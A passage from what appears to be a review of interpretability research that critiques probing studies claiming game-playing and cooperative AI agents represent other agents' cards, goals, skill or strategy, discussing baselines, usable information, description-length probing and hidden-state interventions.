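The researcher trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B and the activations A together, then compares their losses. Subtracting the baseline's information from that of the activations would instead give the activations a lower score for lacking information that B already provides.

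Subtraction and conditional probing can give different results, as the tight and loose opponents show. Suppose an agent holding Q stores only its opponent's type, and the researcher probes for the opponent's card. The type alone gives no information about the card, because both types receive J and K equally often. The visible action alone gives 0.31 bits, so subtracting this baseline from the probe's result of zero yields −0.31. Together, the type and the action give 0.50 bits, because a bet from a tight opponent always means K. Conditional probing therefore attributes 0.19 bits to the activations. Accuracy would not show this contribution, because the best guess is right in 75% of hands with or without the type.

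The choice of baseline determines what the result means. If B is the whole history H, ordinary mutual information is always zero:

I(Z; A | H) = 0.

The network computes its activations A from the history H, so A tells nothing new to anyone who knows H and the network's weights. A can still add usable information, as with the opponents that either always repeat their previous action or always switch. If both actions are equally common and A encodes whether two successive actions match, a linear probe gains one full bit that it could not extract from the actions themselves. Conditioning on the history therefore measures how much more accessible the network has made the information, while conditioning on the current observation can show that A retains information from earlier steps.

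Usable information is never negative in theory, because a predictor can ignore its input, but estimates on test data can be negative when a probe generalises badly. Xu and colleagues show that R², the share of variation that a linear regression explains, is a special case of usable information, apart from its scale. *SkyNet* reports that probes for the true difference in scores between players had an R² of −1.06 on its baseline agent and −0.33 on a version with extra training tasks, and treats the change as a sign of better alignment with the hidden state. But both probes did worse than always predicting the average, so neither result shows that the activations encode the score difference linearly.

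### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov measure how hard it is to learn a fact from the activations. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

In the online version, the sender transmits n labels in blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. The first block costs log₂ C bits per label, where C is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total is

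L = t₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations), for i from 1 to S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the block that follows. A probe that learns quickly shortens the code. The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σⱼ log₂ p_θ(yⱼ | xⱼ)].

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the activations and label in case j, θ is the probe's weights, α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after fitting. The KL term is a penalty for moving from α to β, so a complicated probe has to offset it by predicting better.

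Sending the opponent's card for 1,000 hands of the three-card game takes 1,000 bits without activations. If the activations contain the bet or check, it takes about 541 bits, plus the bits needed to learn the rule.

Description length can distinguish tasks when accuracy fails to. On ELMo's word layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on random tags and only 93.7% on real ones, but the random tags took 302,000 bits to describe and the real tags 173,000. Accuracy failed to separate the two tasks correctly for eight of ten probe designs, while description length separated them correctly for all ten. A short description still doesn't show that the agent uses a fact or that the fact was hidden, since a face-up card would have one of the shortest descriptions.

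### The deception check

Bluffs are a direct test for leaked information. An agent that infers the opponent's card from the betting should be wrong when the opponent bluffs, because a successful bluff looks the same as an honest bet. A probe on the agent's activations should be wrong on those hands too.

The effect is visible in the information each hand contributes, log₂(p/p₀), where p is the probability given to the true card and p₀ is its probability before the action. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this pointwise value can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better to ignore its input. The values below are for an agent that holds Q against an opponent who bluffs with J one time in three.

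| Opponent's card and action | Hands out of six | Probability given to the true card | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, bet | 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| J, bet (bluff) | 1 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| J, check | 2 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

On average, the action provides 0.46 bits of information about the card. A probe that uses only the action predicts K on every bluff, so its accuracy is 0% on bluffs but 83.3% overall. If a probe often predicts J on bluffs, the card has reached the activations or the probe's data by some other route. For example, some training methods give a helper network every player's cards, and a programming mistake could pass them to the agent.

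A weak leak may leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the activations also contain a copy of the opponent's card that is right 70% of the time. After a bet, K remains the better guess whatever the copy shows, so the probe still scores 83.3% overall and 0% on bluffs. But it gives J an average probability of 34% when the opponent is bluffing and 22% when the bet is honest. Without a leak, both figures would be 25%, because the agent has seen the same thing in both cases. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy and also compare the probabilities the probe gives J on bluffs and on honest bets with the same history.

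The check needs care in richer games, where a bluffer may bet larger amounts or act more slowly. An agent can legitimately detect some bluffs from these cues, so the right comparison is with a strong predictor that sees the same history. Passing the check is also weak evidence that the agent models other agents, because a probe that reads only the word "bet" passes it.

Stories about false beliefs allow a similar separation. In one that Bortoletto and colleagues use, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If the barista doesn't see the swap, the barista still believes the jug contains oat milk. The researchers label the jug's contents and the barista's belief separately, and a probe that always predicts the true contents will be wrong about the belief.

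### Belinkov's objections and later answers

Belinkov groups the objections to probing into five areas. Control tasks and baselines largely address one of them, the lack of a standard of comparison. Belinkov concludes that they support relative claims (for example, that a fact is easier to extract from one layer than from another) better than absolute claims about what a network represents.

Researchers still disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the information present. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity if they report only one, and recommends showing the trade-off between them. Measures of usable information do not settle the dispute, but they make the choice explicit because each result refers to a stated set of predictors. For game-playing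 agents, a linear probe on the last hidden layer is worth including for a practical reason. The output layer usually computes weighted sums of those activations, so a linear probe finds information in a form that the output layer could use.

Belinkov's most serious objection to probes is that they do not show what the network uses, and no control task or baseline can answer it. Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with tense supports this objection. Belinkov also reviews early experiments that altered activations, and their results conflict on whether networks rely on what probes find.

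The data also represent the task imperfectly, so a result about one trained network and one set of opponents may not extend to others. Later studies have begun to test this by varying the inputs. Bortoletto and colleagues found that prompt changes that preserved meaning could reduce a probe's accuracy on other people's beliefs, while Sobotka and colleagues report stable results when they changed the wording and presentation of their games.

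The last objection is that the researcher must decide in advance what to look for, and better baselines do not help with this. For example, a researcher who probes for an opponent's exact bluffing rate may get a poor score and miss the one bit that guides the agent's play, which is whether the opponent is tight or loose. Belinkov describes one attempt to avoid this problem, in which Michael, Botha and Tenney let a probe form its own categories and recovered some familiar ones along with new ones.

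## Studies that decode other agents' goals, cards and positions

Researchers have probed game-playing agents for where another agent is heading, which cards an opponent holds and which building an enemy team will attack next. The probes usually score well above chance, but most of the studies don't compare them with a simple rule that uses the same observations, such as "every agent goes to the nearest landmark". That comparison would show how much of the score requires any inference about the other player.

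### Where other agents are going

Matiisen and colleagues trained their three landmark agents for 100,000 episodes, froze the networks and recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they fitted a separate linear readout to predict from an agent's activations which landmark each agent would cover at the end of the episode. They fitted the same kind of readout to the agent's observation and to its output.

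The first hidden layer gave the best predictions of the other agents' landmarks, with 50% to 70% accuracy. In the 2023 journal version, Matiisen and colleagues report 55% to 80%, with accuracy rising as the episode goes on. Predictions from the observation and the output were close to the 33% expected by chance. The second hidden layer did worse than the first, and the researchers suggest that it loses some of the information because it is more involved in choosing the action. This matters for causal use because the output layer receives only the second layer's output.

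The observation includes the other agents' positions but not their velocities, and the agents have no memory, so an agent can't tell which way another agent is moving. Any guess about its destination has to come from the agents' current positions, and the obvious guess is the nearest landmark. Matiisen and colleagues suggest this may be why the readout beats chance even at the first step.

It would also explain why the hidden layer does better than the observation. To find out which of two landmarks, at l₁ and l₂, is nearer to an agent at a, one can compare the squared distances:

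|a − l₁|² − |a − l₂|² = |l₁|² − |l₂|² − 2a·(l₁ − l₂).

Every term on the right is a product of coordinates. A linear readout can only add up coordinates with fixed weights, so it can't make this comparison from the raw observation. A hidden layer can approximate the comparison, which is useful because the reward depends on how far each landmark is from the closest agent.

The missing baseline is therefore the nearest-landmark rule, which can be computed from the 14 observed numbers alone. At the last step, the rule should almost always be right and would beat the readout, since an agent covers a landmark by being close to it. If the rule also matched the readout earlier in the episode, the activations would contain the geometry of the scene but nothing that should be called an intention. Matiisen and colleagues call their version of intention reading rather simplistic for a related reason,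 that it uses only a single observation, but they regard it as a building block for reading more complex intentions.

A readout that detects only the agent's own destination can be right about another agent's half the time when all three end up at different landmarks. If it identifies the agent's own landmark only with probability q, and then picks one of the two remaining landmarks at random for another agent, its accuracy is

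q/2 + (1 − q)/4 = (1 + q)/4.

This baseline gives 33% when the readout contains no information about the agent's own landmark. Matiisen and colleagues found that the agent's own landmark was generally easier to decode than the others', so the baseline should lie well above 33%. However, it can't reach the 55% to 80% reported in the journal version, so those scores require some information about the other agents, if only their positions.

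Even at the last step, the readout was still below 100% accurate. Matiisen and colleagues think this is because an agent needs to know only whether its own intended landmark will be free, not which of the other two agents will take which of the other two landmarks. If so, it would be better to probe for whether the intended landmark will be free.

### The test with fixed partners

Under the standard training method, each partner always appeared in the same place in an agent's observation, and the three agents settled into a fixed division of the landmarks. To test whether the agents could do without this division, Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent with two "Sheldon" partners, each of which always goes straight to its own fixed landmark. The group succeeded if the trained agent covered the remaining landmark.

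The table shows one training run. The first number in each cell is how often the agent covered that landmark when the three trained agents succeeded together. The second is how often the group succeeded when the fixed partners left only that landmark free.

| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
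| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

Three trained agents together succeeded in 48% of episodes. A trained agent with fixed partners did better than that when its favourite landmark was free, because the partners always covered theirs. When only its least favourite landmark was free, the group almost always failed. The trained agents seem to have relied on habit, since an agent that worked out where its partners were going and took the remaining landmark would have done about equally well whichever one was free.

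This result and the decoding scores come from different agents, so together they do not show that the agents represented their partners' goals without using them. Matiisen and colleagues took their main decoding scores from the agents trained with shuffling, which prevents a fixed division of landmarks. These agents covered all three landmarks in 43.0% of episodes with each other and in 40.4% with fixed partners, so they coped with unfamiliar partners nearly as well as with familiar ones.

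The shuffled agents' success doesn't show that they estimated anyone's goal either. A policy that moves towards a landmark with nobody near it would also do reasonably well beside partners that go straight to their landmarks. The average number of collisions rose about tenfold when the shuffled agents played with fixed partners, which suggests that they did not foresee their partners' paths very well. However, partners that go straight to their landmarks may cause some of those collisions.

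More variety in training did not always help. Matiisen and colleagues also trained several alternative networks for each position, so that every agent met different partners. These agents had the highest success rate with each other, 60.8%, but succeeded only 29.5% of the time with fixed partners because they still developed favourite landmarks.

### Which cards the opponent holds

An opponent's hand is hidden from the agent, unlike a landmark agent's position. Mohan recorded 6,000 games of Indian Rummy in which a trained agent played three rule-based opponents. At each of the agent's decisions, a linear probe received the 256 activations of the last shared layer and scored each of the 52 cards by how likely the opponent was to hold it. Mohan compared the probe with card counting.

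| Method | AUC | Share of the opponent's cards among the 13 ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen card from the opponent's hand above a randomly chosen card that isn't in it.

Mohan concludes that the network has learned to use the game's history to predict the opponent's hand. But some of the opponent's cards can be known from that history without prediction. In rummy, a player begins each turn by taking either an unknown card from the deck or the face-up card from the open pile. If the opponent takes the seven of hearts from the open pile and hasn't discarded it since, they must still hold it. The agent's input lists these open pickups, but Mohan's card counter doesn't use them and treats the seven of hearts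 like any other unseen card.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Card counting finds 37.3% of the hand, which corresponds to an even spread over about 35 unseen cards, since 13/35 is 37%. Suppose the opponent holds k cards that it picked up openly. A card counter that remembers them gets those k right and guesses the other 13 − k from the remaining 35 − k unseen cards. The expected number of correct cards is

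k + (13 − k)² / (35 − k).

This counter would find 40% of the hand with one remembered card, 44% with two, and 47% with three, which is the probe's score. Matching the probe's AUC would take fewer cards. A card known for certain ranks above every card that the opponent doesn't hold, and between one and two such cards would raise the counter's AUC from 0.710 to the probe's 0.744. Whether remembered pickups explain the whole gain depends on how many of them the opponents typically held.

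Some inference probably does take place in rummy. A player who picks up the seven of hearts is likely to hold the six or eight of hearts, or another seven, because rummy hands consist of runs and sets. A player who discards the seven probably has no use for its neighbours. A researcher could isolate this inference by scoring the probe only on cards that were not picked up openly and testing whether it still beats card counting.

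An untrained copy of the network would also be a useful comparison. Mohan's network begins with filters that combine cards of neighbouring ranks in the same suit, and others that combine cards of the same rank across suits. Even with random weights, these filters would mix information about the seven of hearts with information about the six and the eight. A probe could then itself learn that a pickup makes the neighbouring cards more likely.

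The agent's training history also complicates the claim that its opponent model emerged from reward. Before any reinforcement learning, Mohan trained the network to imitate a rule-based player that tracks the opponent's draws and discards. The network may have learned the relevant features then. Mohan also trained an agent without this step, and after about 7,000 updates it performed about as well as the main agent. Running the same probe on that agent would show whether reward alone produces the same result.

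Training on reward alone does not always make hidden cards decodable. In *SkyNet*, a linear probe found information about them only in a version of the agent trained on additional tasks. In that version, the probe explained about 17% of the variation in the opponent's total and about 8% for the agent's own hidden cards, which the agent can't see either.

### A player's own chances in poker

Kamel and colleagues trained a transformer the size of GPT-2, an early language model, to fill in missing parts of poker game records. The network never played for reward. The records covered more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the rest of the table. The researchers generated these hands with simulated players, each with a random style, including a random tendency to bluff.

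To look for something uncertain inside the network, the researchers probed for equity, a player's chance of winning the hand, estimated by simulation. They hid everyone's private cards except player one's and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict player one's equity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the true values, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 35% of the variation.

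Kamel and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has developed an internal representation of hand strength and, more broadly, beliefs about the hidden state of the game. But most of what determines a player's equity is visible in this experiment. Two aces are a much better start than a seven and a two, whoever the opponents are and however they have bet. A predictor could estimate equity well from player one's cards and the shared cards alone. The experiment needed such a predictor as a baseline. Without it, the correlation doesn't show whether the network infers other players' hands from their bets.

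The results by layer support this suspicion. Equity was easiest to decode in the earliest layers and became harder to decode after about the fifth. Kamel and colleagues attribute the decline to compression, with later layers keeping only what helps predict the next item of the record. A simpler explanation for the good early scores is that the early layers still hold the individual cards in recognisable form, and the probe computes hand strength from them.

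Their other main result comes from probing for the rank of a hand (a pair, two pairs and so on), which follows from the visible cards by fixed rules. A linear probe identified the rank in about 80% of cases and a probe with a hidden layer in about 98%. Both received the same activations, so the difference must come from the second probe's greater flexibility. This shows that a probe can do much of the computation itself. Testing a probe on an untrained transformer would help to show how much of the 98% comes from training.

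In the theoretical part of their paper, Kamel and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment that would decode how likely each possible opponent hand is and then edit that belief. The experiments they report cover hand rank, equity and the type of a missing action. They leave extracting the network's beliefs about the game to future work.

### Capture the Flag and OpenAI Five

Two earlier studies applied the same idea to some of the best-known game-playing systems of their time. They are now mostly of historical interest, but later studies share some of their omissions.

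In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play it in the video game Quake III Arena, using only the screen image and the points that players score. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and applied each at five time offsets into the past and future. They fitted a linear probe to each of the resulting 200 facts on 4.5 million moments of play, and held out whole episodes for testing.

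One fact that Jaderberg and colleagues probed for was whether both flags were lying away from their bases. The probe reached an AUC of 0.91 on their best agent and 0.70 on an agent trained only against itself. They also ran the probes on an untrained network, a control that Matiisen, Mohan and Kamel do not report.

The study does not include a probe on the images. Players in this game can see the status of the flags on their screens, so the images may already show facts such as "an opponent has our flag". Jaderberg and colleagues give some evidence that the network used such displays. They looked at one neuron that responded when an opponent was holding a flag and measured which parts of the image affected it most. At first the opponents themselves had the most effect, but after the agent's team had recovered the flag, the on-screen information did.

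Another neuron was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, and Jaderberg and colleagues compare it to concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or thing. To count as selective for a fact, a neuron had to predict it with more than 97% accuracy using a single threshold. The difficulty of meeting this standard depends on how often the fact is true, because always answering "no" would be 97% accurate for a fact that is true 3% of the time. The neuron's existence also doesn't show how the agent used the information. Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate who carried the flag, but they had mostly stopped by the end.

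OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it beat the reigning world champions, OG, and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. They write that strong play requires, among other things, modelling the opponent's behaviour, because a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Each of the five characters has its own copy of a 4,096-unit recurrent network, which receives about 16,000 numbers at each step.

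Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained nonlinear probes to predict future events from the recurrent network's hidden state. The events included the player's arrival at a place on the map, the player's destruction of a tower and the enemy's destruction of an allied building. Instead of a yes or no, the target for each event was a number that grows as the event comes closer:

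y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t).

x_t is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The network acts 7.5 times per second, so an event one minute away is 450 steps away and has a target of about 0.61. Since the system trained on slices of only 34 seconds, Raiman and colleagues used the probe's own prediction at the end of each slice to estimate what came later.

The probes could often predict a building's destruction 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions of the player's own targets barely improved after version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the enemy's targets kept improving through the last version tested, the 56,000th. In one game against OG, the probe predicted an attack on a tower, then stopped predicting it when an enemy character arrived to defend.

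Raiman and colleagues interpret the predictions of a team's own targets as evidence of planning, but they did not train the same probes on the 16,000 observed numbers. A spectator who sees several enemy characters next to a damaged tower can also predict that the tower will fall, without knowing the players' plans. The improvement in these predictions during training is better evidence, because later versions of the network received the same kind of observations as earlier ones. But a network's play also changes during training, and if both teams become more consistent, their next targets become easier to predict from the same information. Testing all versions on one fixed set of games would separate these explanations.

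*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper, probes driving policies for predictions about surrounding vehicles and for the car's own plans.

### Predicting a partner's next move

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured partner modelling in Overcooked by how well an agent predicts its partner's movements. They first trained partners of different skill levels, keeping copies from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent to cook with these partners in many different kitchens.

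The new agent has a recurrent network that summarises the episode so far in a vector z. One part of the agent uses z to choose an action. Another part uses z and the chosen action to predict the next state of the kitchen, and training rewards the agent for doing both well:

objective = reward from cooking − λ · prediction error.

Zhang and colleagues derived the partner's predicted move (up, down, left, right or stay) by comparing its position in the predicted state with its current position. They explicitly treated the accuracy of this prediction as a proxy for a learned representation of the partner. Accuracy was well above chance with both AI and human partners.

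This measure is different from a probe's score. The next state includes the partner's new position, so the agent was trained to predict the partner's movements, and its success can't show that reward alone leads to a partner model. Chance is also a weak baseline, because a cook carrying an onion towards an empty pot will probably keep going, whoever the cook is, and a cook who has been standing still may well stay there. The agent should be compared with a predictor that sees only the current state of the kitchen, which would show whether the agent uses anything from earlier in the episode, such as knowledge of this particular partner.

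The agent predicted people's movements more accurately in games that went well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. The result would look the same if the agent expected every partner to play competently, because it would then be right more often about the people who did.

Two further analyses come closer to showing that the agent models its individual partner. A linear classifier on z predicted whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy rose during the episode, as one would expect if the agent were gathering evidence. The same kind of classifier failed on an agent that had trained only with itself. That agent also hadn't learned to predict the next state, so the comparison can't separate the effect of next-state prediction from that of meeting varied partners. The classifier may also have learned to recognise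 individual partners, because each one appeared in many episodes. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to games with people, the players it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The relationship was loose, but it suggests that the classifier detected something more general than the training partners' identities.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent behaves differently towards partners of different skill. They looked for states of the kitchen that the agent had visited more than ten times with partners from each stage, and ignored the first ten steps of every episode. For each state s, they calculated the mutual information between the agent's action A and the partner's stage Z:

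I(A; Z | S = s) = (1/3) Σ_z KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s)).

Here π(a | s, z) is how often the agent chose each action with partners from stage z, π̄ is the average over the three stages, and KL measures how far one distribution is from the other. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with all partners. With a limited number of visits, chance will push it above zero, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the stages shuffled among episodes. The real values were significantly higher than the shuffled ones for every agent in all five standard kitchens.

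In one example, the agent is holding an onion, and a soup needs three. One pot already contains two onions, and a nearer pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, and Zhang and colleagues think it expects the partner to bring the third. With a less trained partner, it tends to go to the fuller pot and complete a soup by itself.

Because the visible state of the kitchen is the same in both cases, the agent's choice must depend on what happened earlier in the episode. None of the other studies in this section shows this dependence on earlier events. Still, the agent may not use the estimate of skill that the classifier decodes from z. Less trained partners also behave differently, such as by leaving pots untouched for a long time, and an agent could respond to those events directly without estimating the partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues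 acknowledge that they don't fully understand why learning to predict the next state improves coordination, and that z captures a partner's broad level of skill better than its specific intentions.

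## Experiments that change whether knowing the partner pays

Decoding a partner's traits from one trained agent can't show why the information is there. It may have helped the agent earn reward, or it may be a by-product of watching the partner for several hundred steps. To tell these apart, researchers train similar agents under two conditions, one where information about the partner helps the agent choose better actions and one where it makes no difference. They then compare how well a probe decodes the partner's traits from each agent.

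A probe may do well whether or not the agent had a use for the information, as in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with tense. The probe's score on the agent that had no use for the information is therefore the baseline, and only the amount by which the other agent's score exceeds it can be attributed to reward.

In the three-card game, a researcher could train one agent against opponents that all bluff one time in three, and another against the mix of tight and loose opponents. Only the second agent could earn more by learning each opponent's type. The researcher would then let both agents play tight and loose opponents, and probe both agents for the opponent's type.

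A difference in scores could still mislead, because the two agents play differently and therefore see different things. An agent that folds to every bet never sees the jacks that a loose opponent bets with, and its lower score might come entirely from having less information about the opponent. Feeding the same recorded games to both networks would rule that out, as with the successive versions of OpenAI Five.

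### Partner speed in Overcooked

Mon-Williams and colleagues applied this design to Overcooked. Their partners can either prepare ingredients or serve soup, and each partner has a separate cooldown (the number of steps between actions) for each task. The researchers drew the two cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The agent has a fixed cooldown of 2 and an extra action that sets which task the partner works on. A partner with a cooldown of 1 for preparing and 9 for serving is much more useful when it prepares, so the best assignment depends on the partner's hidden cooldowns.

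The researchers compared four kinds of agent.

| Agent | Memory | Partners in training | Assigns the partner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | many | yes |
| Single-partner | yes | one | yes |
| Non-influential | yes | many | no |
| Memoryless | no | many | yes |

Over the five kitchen layouts, the full agent delivered more soup than the single-partner and memoryless agents. It also matched partners to tasks better, with a higher correlation between a partner's relative speed at a task and the time that partner spent on it.

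For the probes, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran each of the three agents with memory alongside 46 partners in each of the five layouts, with 20 episodes per combination, or 4,600 episodes for each kind of agent. For each of the two tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict the partner's speed from the hidden state averaged from the start of the episode up to step t. They repeated this for many values of t.

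At the first step, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose for all three agents during the episode. It was highest for the full agent and lowest for the non-influential one, which scored below even the agent trained with a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents come to model their partners when they can influence their partners' behavior.

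### Other explanations for the probe curves

Training never rewarded the single-partner agent for distinguishing between partners, because it had only one. Its hidden state still carried information about partner speed, so part of the full agent's score probably has nothing to do with reward for modelling partners. The gap between the two agents' scores is evidence that varied training partners made a difference, but they may have done so by exposing the full agent to more varied situations in the kitchen, which would make many facts easier to decode.

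The order of the other two scores is harder to explain. If decodability depended only on how useful the information had been in training, the single-partner agent should have scored lowest. The non-influential agent had at least some use for knowing its partner's speed, since it could do more of the preparing itself when the partner was slow at it.

Differences in what the agents saw could produce this order. The non-influential agent's partner worked on one task until the researchers switched it to the other halfway through. If the switch came in the middle of each episode, the agent couldn't see the partner's speed on the second task before then. Until the switch, no probe could predict that speed better than chance if the two speeds were independent. The single-partner agent could move its partner between tasks from the start, so it could see the partner work on both.

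The agent's own assignments may also give the probe information about the partner's relative speed. The policy chooses every action from the hidden state, so the hidden state must contain whatever determines the current assignment. Averaged over many steps, the hidden state can reveal how much of the time the agent kept its partner on each task. The full agent tends to keep partners on the task they do faster, so a probe could predict a partner's relative speed from this average alone. A probe on the non-influential agent can't do this, because that agent makes no assignments.

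For a fairer comparison, a researcher could record the full agent's assignments and impose them on the partners of an agent that can't choose. Both agents would then see their partners working on the same tasks for the same amount of time. The researcher could also compare each probe with one trained only on the history of assignments.

Averaging the hidden states creates another problem, because averaging over more steps can raise the probe's accuracy even if the network has no memory. Suppose a memoryless network has a unit that is active whenever the partner is holding an onion, which happens in 30% of steps with one partner and 20% with another. A guess at the partner's identity based on the unit at a single step would be right 55% of the time. If the steps are independent, accuracy would rise to about 88% with the average over 100 steps and about 99% with the average over 400. Successive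 steps in a real game resemble each other, so accuracy would still rise, but more slowly. The upward curves therefore don't show that the agents accumulated evidence in memory. Probing the hidden state at a single step would be a better test, as would running the same analysis on the memoryless agent.

The random-number baseline doesn't help rule out these explanations either. Random numbers contain no information about the partner, so beating them shows only that the hidden states contain some, and an untrained network's hidden states probably would too. The probe's test episodes contained no new combinations of speeds, so it could also succeed by recognising combinations it had already seen. The test speeds allow only 25 combinations, so the 46 partners can't all have come from them.

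Some of the difference between conditions may also be due to chance variation between networks. For each layout, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained with five random seeds and kept only the agent with the highest reward, which leaves one network per layout and condition.

When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent itself faster than a cooldown of 2, it settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties. This suggests a cleaner experiment that varies only the agent's own speed, which would change how much the partner matters while leaving the partners and the available actions the same. The researchers don't report probe scores for these faster agents.

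### Switching partners and removing sight

If an agent tracks its partner's abilities, it should notice when they change. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another agent on 600-step episodes, half of which had the partner change at a random point 30% to 70% of the way through. In the tests, a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving was always replaced at step 300 by one that was slow at preparing and fast at serving.

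Soup production recovered after the switch in all three layouts tested. Before step 300 the agent mostly assigned preparing, and afterwards it mostly assigned serving. Its hidden states, plotted in two dimensions, also moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner towards that of the second.

This is good evidence that the agent adapts within an episode rather than following one fixed plan for every partner. But a simple rule such as "change the partner's task when no soup has come out for a while" could also produce the recovery, and it needs only a timer, not an estimate of how fast anyone works. The movement of the hidden states doesn't rule this out, because the assignments and the state of the kitchen change at the same time as the partner.

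In the third experiment, a "blind" agent observed only its own position, its orientation and the object it was holding. Its partners only prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they acted at random. In the tests, three partners acted at random in 0%, 5% or 10% of steps, and three in 90%, 95% or 100%. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a memoryless agent.

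Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling, but their evidence is performance, and they give no probe accuracy for the blind agents. The memoryless agent's low score may have little to do with partners, because an agent that sees only its own square and can't remember where it has been will have trouble cooking with anyone. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, because both agents have memory. But the test partners were either nearly perfect or nearly useless, so an agent could do well by trying to collect a soup and fetching an onion whenever the attempt fails. Such an agent would do more of the work with a poor partner without storing anything about that partner.

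None of these experiments changed a hidden state to see whether the agent's choices would change. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a step in that direction for future work. They would start an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner, and test whether it adapts faster than an agent that starts afresh. Faster adaptation would show that the memory is useful. But the transplanted state might contain only "keep the partner on preparing", so the test would be more informative if the kitchen had changed so that a different assignment was best for the same partner.

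### Opponent strategy in matching pennies

An earlier study did alter the hidden state. *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow et al., 2022), a conference abstract, describes a recurrent network that learned a competitive game against many computer opponents. The network was an actor-critic, which learns a policy together with an estimate of how much reward to expect. A linear classifier identified the opponent from the network's activity with 96% accuracy.

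In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a network to play matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. The network faced 310 opponents in training, and the opponent changed every 150 rounds. Some opponents repeated a fixed pattern, some responded to recent choices and outcomes, and some looked for biases in the network's play. The network's only inputs were its own previous choice and whether it had won.

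After a change of opponent, the network adapted within about 20 rounds. By then a classifier could identify the opponent from the network's activity with 95% accuracy, and after 50 rounds with 100%. The same classifier still worked after the network had spent 450 rounds playing others, so the network's representation of each opponent was stable. However, the network's previous choice and result reveal what the opponent played, so a classifier trained directly on the last 20 rounds of play might do just as well. Ostrow and colleagues don't report one.

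Ostrow and colleagues report that decodability and adaptive play were significantly correlated as training progressed. This comparison between stages of training is weaker evidence than a comparison between conditions, because any two things that improve with training will be correlated. They also trained agents against a single class of opponent, but used those agents only to judge performance. Probing those agents for opponents they never had to tell apart would have provided a comparison between conditions.

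For the intervention, Ostrow and colleagues moved the hidden state s to the place that the classifier associates with a different opponent:

s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws).

The rows of W are the directions that the classifier uses, and ĉ is the new position along them. These directions are at right angles to the one that directly controls the choice of penny, so the change could affect play only through the rest of the network. The share of rounds won dropped to the level of random play. The classifier's accuracy necessarily dropped to zero, because the edit moves the state to where the classifier predicts a different opponent.

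Ostrow and colleagues infer that the representation of the opponent contributes causally to performance. The drop in reward shows that something in those directions matters, but it is less clear whether it matters because it carries information about the opponent. The edit could have made the network play at random just by scrambling its memory, and they report no edit of the same size in random directions to rule this out.

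Suppose the network wins a round by matching its opponent's choice, and that one opponent always plays heads while another always plays tails. A network that faces the first opponent with a memory of the second should play tails and lose every round, which is worse than playing randomly. An average over many pairs of opponents could hide such cases, because the wrong strategy does badly against some opponents and well against others. Reporting the network's choices for each pair would show whether it played the best response to the remembered opponent.

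### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

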